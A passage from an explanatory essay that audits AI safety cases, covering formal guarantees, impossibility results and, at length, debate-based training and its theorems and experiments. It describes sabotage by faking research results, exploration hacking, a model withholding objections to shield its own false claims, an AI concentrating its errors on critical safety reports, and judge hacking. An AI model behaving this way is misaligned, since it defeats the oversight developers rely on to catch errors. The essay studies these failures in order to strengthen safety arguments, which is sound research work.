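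The value of a separate test depends on how often the system would fail it. In the earlier example, a system whose assumptions are false gives harmful answers 1% of the time, so it has a 0.004% chance of answering 1,000 representative prompts without giving a harmful answer. Passing that test would lower the probability that the assumptions are false from 10% to about 0.0005%. If the system gave harmful answers 0.01% of the time, it would pass 90% of the time, and the probability would fall only to 9.1%. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, and 1,000 representative prompts are not a severe test for rare failures.

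Backup components raise the same problem. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, warn that engineers can't assume that two software channels fail independently, so they can't simply multiply the two failure rates. There is an exception for a backup so simple that it might be *perfect*, meaning that it would never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyze systems of this kind, and the resulting bound is

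P(both fail) ≤ (failure rate of the main channel) × (probability that the backup is imperfect).

The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden payment once in 1,000 requests, and a small program that blocks such payments has a 5% chance of containing a bug. A forbidden payment then gets through at most once in 20,000 requests. This bound depends on both figures being right, and a misunderstanding about which payments are forbidden could make both too low. But a short program, unlike a large network, can plausibly be perfect, so a proof about the program may reduce the risk more than a proof about the network's training.

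### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs to carry much more of the safety case. They propose giving an AI system three additional components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

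This approach needs no assumption about the optimizer, because the AI can be an opaque network trained in any way. The guarantee instead assumes that the world model is accurate enough, the specification covers the harms that matter, and the verifier is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

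The world model behind such a guarantee may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, that is 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The bound is cautious because it counts every error in the model as a failure.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality. One related proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond current biology. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers examine specific threats directly, but still wants formal verification among the methods they use.

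*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. A model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller when they diverge. This is a good answer for a power grid or a robot, where engineers know which quantities to bound. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because a world model conservative enough to cover everything people might do with the assistant's advice may rule out most useful advice.

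Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. But a safety guarantee has to cover every possible course of events, not just the one that a dangerous plan relies on.

ARIA, a British government research agency, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI on these ideas since 2024. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the needed abilities. In the programme's 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann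 expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, the same weak spot the critics had identified, and that people will have to audit them.

### Arguments that no general guarantee is possible

Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that classify any AI system as aligned or not, over every possible input. A procedure is *sound* if it never approves a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three:

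1. Checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete procedure would be too slow in the worst case unless P = NP.
2. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could behave well on all of them.

The second argument covers less than Agarwal suggests, because it applies only to verifiers that test a system from the outside, not to those that analyze its weights. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a procedure that tries no input there can't tell them apart. But a procedure that can read the system's parameters only has to look at θ.

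A safety case also doesn't need completeness, because rejecting an aligned system wastes money, while approving a misaligned one can cause harm. The practical question is how much a sound and fast verifier can approve. Agarwal trained a tiny network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The verifier could certify up to 49% of the square, but for the whole square it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Language models are vastly larger, and nobody can define the set of prompts that matter the way Agarwal defined the square.

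*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more broadly that people disagree about what AI should be aligned to, and that their values change, partly because of AI. Rare failures also add up at scale, since a rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Aligned systems can also behave badly together. Großmann cites an experiment in which teams of models trained on one set of ethical principles met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethics. A theorem about one model doesn't cover this kind of harm, even if all its assumptions hold.

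Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings, and objects to Guaranteed Safe AI mainly because its guarantees remain conditional on the world model and specification. The objection is correct, and it means that P(A) will stay below 1 in an open environment. Such guarantees still have some value, and a developer can raise P(A) by restricting what the system does. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, likewise proposes reading impossibility results as design rules.

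### Criticism of alignment safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but argue that alignment researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not only because they don't crash in tests. Alignment safety cases, by contrast, are mostly written to justify deploying a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. One published case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", where the document is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

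A regret bound offered in support of the claim "this model is safe" would leave out the same step, because the reader still needs an argument that low regret leads to little harm. But a theorem about training concerns how developers built the model, and Feakins and colleagues want more evidence of that kind.

Some of what Feakins and colleagues criticize was deliberate. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework is one of the main targets, chose to focus on deployment and noted that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases themselves, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

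Frontier AI lacks the industry standards that other safety cases rely on, and formal methods will probably struggle with large networks. AI developers also often can't predict how a change in training will affect behavior, whereas aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a design change affects the risk of failure. Starting the safety case earlier would help, but much of the evidence would still come from testing the finished model.

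### A model statement

Agarwal asks that every safety claim specify what it guarantees and what it doesn't cover. A short statement can do this for a theorem. The example below uses an invented company and invented figures.

A company trained its customer-service model with χPO on 50,000 comparisons. A theorem bounds how far the model's true reward can fall below that of any policy the data cover well. For a model of this size, the bound exceeds the full range of rewards, so it does not limit the rate of harmful answers. The company confirmed only one of the theorem's five assumptions. Generation logs showed that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Training on comparisons of another model's responses would make the theorem inapplicable. Repeated labels on 2,000 pairs showed that labelers' choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model for the true reward, with predicted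 win rates off by up to 9 points for long answers. Five training runs ended within 1% of the same loss, but all five may have missed the best fit to the data. The company did not check whether the network can represent the optimal policy. It also did not check whether β suits the coverage of the best policy, because nobody knows that policy. It used the theorem only as a reason to try χPO, and chose it over a KL penalty after comparing the two in an experiment. The safety claim rests on a separate test, in which reviewers who had not labeled the training data read the model's answers to 3,000 randomly chosen customer prompts and found none harmful. If they can recognize harmful answers, the rate on such prompts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The test did not cover deliberate attacks. If the company retrained the model, opened it to new kinds of customers or let it issue refunds, it would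 have to repeat the test before relying on the claim again.

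## A full audit: training by debate

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge can check that without understanding the program.

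The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to support such training with *asymptotic guarantees*. These are proofs that a system will meet a specification if developers give the process enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Like other convergence guarantees, they don't show how much is enough, so the team wants to combine them with evidence that real training converges.

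### The safety case and its two oracles

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how such a guarantee could support a decision to deploy. In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent runs in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacenter. They train the agent by debate and continue this training while it is in use. The safety case makes four claims:

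1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theorems behind the second claim treat the human judge as an oracle that answers any yes/no question in one step. The first claim requires another oracle that is easier to overlook, one that finds equilibria. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce it when they recommend training debaters with standard methods "that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games".

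Developers have neither oracle. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a model would have to simulate them. Self-play would replace the equilibrium finder. Hazan and Koren's lower bound shows that being able to beat any fixed opponent isn't enough to find an equilibrium efficiently in every game. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) discusses two papers that find equilibria of debate games efficiently, but both assume an optimization oracle.

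The second claim also needs a standard of correctness. Buhl and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary process, M, in which the judge assesses every possible line of argument and counterargument. They then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are true. If all the judges share a bias, M has it too, and a perfect equilibrium would reproduce it.

### Why the proofs have to relativize

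Human judgment is a black box, in that people can answer questions but nobody can read the code behind their answers. A proof *relativizes* if it still holds when all parties can query such a black box. A result that doesn't relativize may cover only tasks that someone can write out completely in mathematics.

*Interactive proofs* show how a guarantee can fail when one step relies on human judgment. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. According to a 1992 theorem, one prover can convince the verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof turns the problem into an equation, in which "true" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, and "x and y" becomes x times y. The verifier then tests the equation at random values, such as x = 17.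 If one step asks a person whether a study has a clear flaw, the proof breaks down there. The person can judge a real study, but the verifier would need a judgment on a description with a 17 where a 0 or 1 should be, and no study has such a description. The person's judgment is a black box in this proof, and for some black boxes, a single prover provably can't cover all of PSPACE.

Two competing debaters avoid the problem. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that it also covers PSPACE. Every problem in this class amounts to asking whether, in a certain game where two players take turns, the first can win however the second replies. The debaters play the two sides, and the judge looks only at the final position. The judge can ask a person about that position without affecting the rest of the argument, so this proof relativizes.

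### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. For example, the dishonest debater can claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. The dishonest debater splits the smaller numbers greater than 1 into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime. But to win, the honest debater has to name an interval that contains a factor, and there is no known fast method for finding such an interval.

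Such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. UK AISI's team writes that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty unless someone solves this problem.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids the problem by having one debater write out the whole argument. Suppose the task is to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn:

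1. Alice, the first debater, writes out every step of the review. Wherever the instructions call for human judgment, she predicts what a person would answer.
2. Bob, her opponent, points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a person.

The honest debater needs little more computation than the review itself, even if the opponent has far more. However, Alice must write every step in a form a person could judge. If the AI reached its answer in 10,000 steps, using shortcuts it learned in training, and each step takes another 10,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has 100 million steps. Expanding only the step Bob disputes would reduce this to 20,000, but Alice could then obfuscate again.

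### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change Bob's task. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there until the judge settles a final subclaim. Alice gains an amount proportional to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses that amount if she was wrong.

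Suppose one of ten intervals contains a factor and neither debater knows which. For each interval, Bob gives a probability of 90% to the claim that it contains no factor. If Alice picks one of these claims and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better if she knew where the factor was. But Bob may query Alice's model when he sets his probabilities, so he could use the same knowledge.

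The theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice can secure a stated minimum payoff against any Bob if the argument is stable and she can split the problem into subclaims she can answer. *Soundness* means that for every policy Alice might use, some Bob with limited extra computation keeps her average payoff below a bound that depends on how often she is right.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of nine studies support it, and six do. Two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 3. If only five studies support it, one mistake is enough, so ρ is 5. For a proof with nine steps that must all be correct, ρ is 9.

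Alice may lose with a correct argument if that argument is unstable. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, because soundness doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider requiring stability natural when human judgments are fuzzy, since an argument that depends on many imprecise answers all being right deserves suspicion.

An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and three of the present authors found and fixed an error in its main theorem. Buhl and colleagues had built their sketch around this protocol before its proof was published, which illustrates why a safety case should include the probability that its argument is unsound.

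### How accurate the training has to be

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a policy and the other gives the best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The approximation error α, which is how much either player could still gain, has to satisfy

α < ε/ρ^(d+1),

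where d is the number of levels in the debate. With nine subclaims per level, ρ = 3, five levels and ε = 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time if α is below 0.000014. With ten levels, α would have to be below 0.00000006.

This is extremely demanding, given that payoffs run from roughly −1 to 1, because the game rewards correctness only slightly. An honest Alice can secure a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), or about 0.0014 with five levels, so if training stops 0.01 short of equilibrium, the theorem gives no reason to expect correct answers. In the same example, the theorem allows the debaters to be unable to answer the subclaims on at most 1.4 questions in 100,000, and the same limit applies to unstable arguments.

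The Bob in the proof is also very large. Ignoring constants, he needs about 10^20 operations per bit of the question. His size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, which is 134 million for nine subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. A trained Bob might do well with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob plays close to his best response, since a dishonest Alice can also score well against a weak Bob. Estimating the average to within 0.000014 would also take about five billion debates if payoffs vary by about 1 from debate to debate.

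### Protocols that need less from the opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

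Suppose Alice says that six of the nine studies support her conclusion, and the conclusion is false. At least two of the six must then be misreported, so if Bob draws one of the six at random, he has at least a 1/3 chance of drawing a misreported one. Over five levels, the chance of catching her is at least (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. With about 730 repetitions, that chance rises to 95%, whereas checking every final subclaim would take 59,049 human judgments.

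This guarantee holds for every individual question, while soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than aiming for a Stackelberg equilibrium. They also prove that if the judge is a black box, every protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments for such arguments. Further progress will therefore require a different model of the judge.

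Since Bob only performs a calculation, a developer could perhaps program him instead of training him. Alice would then face a fixed reward, and the equilibrium finder would become an ordinary policy optimizer. It would still have to be a good one, because a liar may win a single debate with probability 242/243, so honesty improves the result by only 0.4 percentage points. Repeating every debate 730 times would make the advantage of honesty obvious but require 730 times as many human judgments.

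Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single prover with no opponent because, they argue, debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. Earlier work showed that no single-prover protocol relativizes for every computation, because the verifier has to check every human answer when the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore look at *robust* computations. Suppose a result stays the same even if 1% of the human answers change. A prover who lies about the result must then have falsified more than 1% of them, and 300 random checks would find a false one with 95% probability. An interactive proof covers the steps that don't involve a person.

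Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one query if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. Developers can encode a database this way, but not a person's judgment.

Some of these guarantees hold against any prover, however developers trained it, so they don't depend on an equilibrium finder. But they require someone to write out the whole computation in advance. That may be possible for a literature review with a fixed procedure, but it is hard to imagine for open-ended research.

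### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Theorems about equilibria usually assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues study what happens when they do.

In one of their examples, the debaters argue over the same question in every round. It has two possible answers, and the first debater can defend either with one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the truth. After hearing the other, the judge adopts whatever answer the second debater supports. The first debater doesn't know which argument is which, and keeps the same answer and argument until they lose.

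If the second debater minimizes worst-case losses, as in the usual formulation, agreeing is as good as any other strategy, because in the worst case this debater loses every round anyway. The first debater has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the uninformative argument. The second debater may then agree every time, leaving both wrong forever, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. If the second debater instead minimizes regret, which leaves out the rounds that nobody could have won, always objecting is optimal, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

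Competition can fail even with the better objective. In another example, competing debaters who minimize regret are wrong in half of all rounds in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Debate can also amplify the judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. In learning from debate, they can add mistakes in proportion to m·k, where m is how many mistakes the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. If m is 20 and the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the learner could be wrong in 20% of rounds, up to a constant factor. These are worst cases, but they show that a low error rate for the judge doesn't guarantee one for the trained model.

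### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well 507 people and several AI models perform as judges. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one of the statements.

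| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. Debate clearly helped human judges, but individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, while the theorems assume a perfect judge. But they judged whole debates, and might do better on the narrow subclaims at the end of a recursive debate. The mixed results for AI judges also matter because Buhl and colleagues rely on a model to simulate human judges.

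Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and judges tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

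Neither of these experiments trained the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions as Alice and criticized them as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and her solutions eventually got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

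This success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that such judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but also stopped Bob from making more detailed arguments.

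These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they don't test the theorems. The debates had one critique and sometimes a rebuttal, with no recursion or probability estimates. Even at peak accuracy, about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Many of those errors probably reflect limited ability rather than dishonesty, but the safety case has to account for them too.

### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

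The first claim in the safety case, that training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, still has little support. Buhl and colleagues expect to prove that an equilibrium with efficient debaters exists, and a developer can observe that further training brings little improvement. It is much harder to show that training has stopped at a global equilibrium rather than a local one. To support the claim that training could find a global equilibrium, they point out that computers can quickly solve related games whose strategies fit in a table. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because debate strategies don't fit in a table.

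Training can also stop improving because a debater never tries some good strategy, perhaps deliberately, as in exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters aren't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. They prefer this to looking for hidden motives because reward, unlike scheming, is well defined.

For the prover-estimator theorem, "substantial" means more than α. In the example with five levels, an exploration guarantee would have to rule out missed gains as small as 0.000014. A flat reward curve can't rule them out, because a strategy the model uses once in a billion debates barely affects the curve, however good the strategy is.

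One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward drops, Bob had been missing good objections. If it doesn't, there is some evidence that she has no hidden weakness. But where one model plays both roles, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, it could protect its own false claims by withholding the same objections during the extra training. Another idea is to estimate how much reward is available by sampling many responses from a trusted model and keeping the best. This gives only a lower bound, because a weaker trusted model may never find the strategies that the stronger one is avoiding.

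Even a perfect exploration guarantee would help only if the judge were reliable. Bob's long critiques earned high reward, so better exploration would have found them sooner.

Buhl and colleagues write that they don't know how to get robust exploration guarantees, and that no strong alignment argument based on their sketch is currently possible. The 2026 theorems strengthen the second claim but don't provide exploration guarantees.

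### Errors that the system chooses

The third and fourth claims depend on a *low-stakes* setting, in which a small number of bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let ρ now stand for the largest loss from a single decision, instead of stability. Let k be the number of decisions before the next retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, online training can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within order ρk√T. If the system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases at equilibrium, the bound becomes

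ρk√T + ρε′T.

If ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, each term is 10,000 after a million decisions, ignoring constants. After 100 million decisions, the first term is 100,000 and the second is a million. Retraining more often reduces only the first term. Both terms are proportional to ρ, so the bound is of little use if one decision could cause a catastrophe.

The bound assumes that every mistake could be as harmful as the worst one, because a system might choose where it makes its mistakes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and 20 of the outputs are critical, such as reports on whether a new model is dangerous. If the errors are random, there is an 82% chance that all 20 critical outputs are correct. If the system chooses its errors, it can falsify all 20 with the same 1% error rate. UK AISI's team points out that standard learning theory treats such failures as random,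 while in the worst case an advanced AI could control them.

Buhl and colleagues want to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many before the datacenter is reset. In a run of 1,000 actions, an error rate of 1% gives 10 bad actions on average, so Z would have to be well above 10. But the average would also be 1% if every action were bad in one run out of 100 and none were bad in the others. An agent that could recognize an important run might make its errors there, so the argument needs a limit on errors in each run as well as on average. The protocol by Li and colleagues could help because its guarantee applies to every question, but an agent could still look for questions that the human judge gets wrong.

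As an extra check, the developers use the finished paper only if it passes every one of several debates. Like other backups, this check helps much less if the debates share a weakness, such as a bias common to all the judges.

### The audit

The table gives the status of each assumption, with "proved" referring to the idealized debates in the theorems.

| Assumption | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
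| Correct answers win at equilibrium if the judge is perfect and arguments are stable | Proved | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on average over questions, Li and colleagues for every question |
| An honest opponent can afford to expose false claims | Proved | The cost is very high in prover-estimator debate and grows as ρ^d in the newer protocol |
| Important research questions have stable arguments that the debaters can answer | Open | Proofs that need every step to be right are unstable |
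| Human judges decide correctly | Tested, with mixed results | Carro and colleagues found 57.6% accuracy after debate, on whole debates instead of final subclaims |
| A model can stand in for human judges | Open | AI judges gave mixed results, and nobody has shown that their errors match people's |
| A few wrong verdicts do little harm to learning | Proved false in the worst case | Lechner and colleagues show that debate can multiply judge errors |
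| Debate training improves accuracy | Tested on mathematics | Kenton and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points, with a limit on the length of critiques |
| Training reaches an approximate global equilibrium | Open | The required accuracy is far beyond what developers can measure |
| The debaters leave no valuable strategy untried | Open | Buhl and colleagues have ideas for an exploration guarantee but no method |
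| Online training keeps the error rate low in deployment | Open | The regret bound assumes that the training objective and retraining work as planned |
| The agent can't do serious harm with the errors it has left | Open | This needs a limit on errors in each run and an analysis of how many bad actions sabotage takes |
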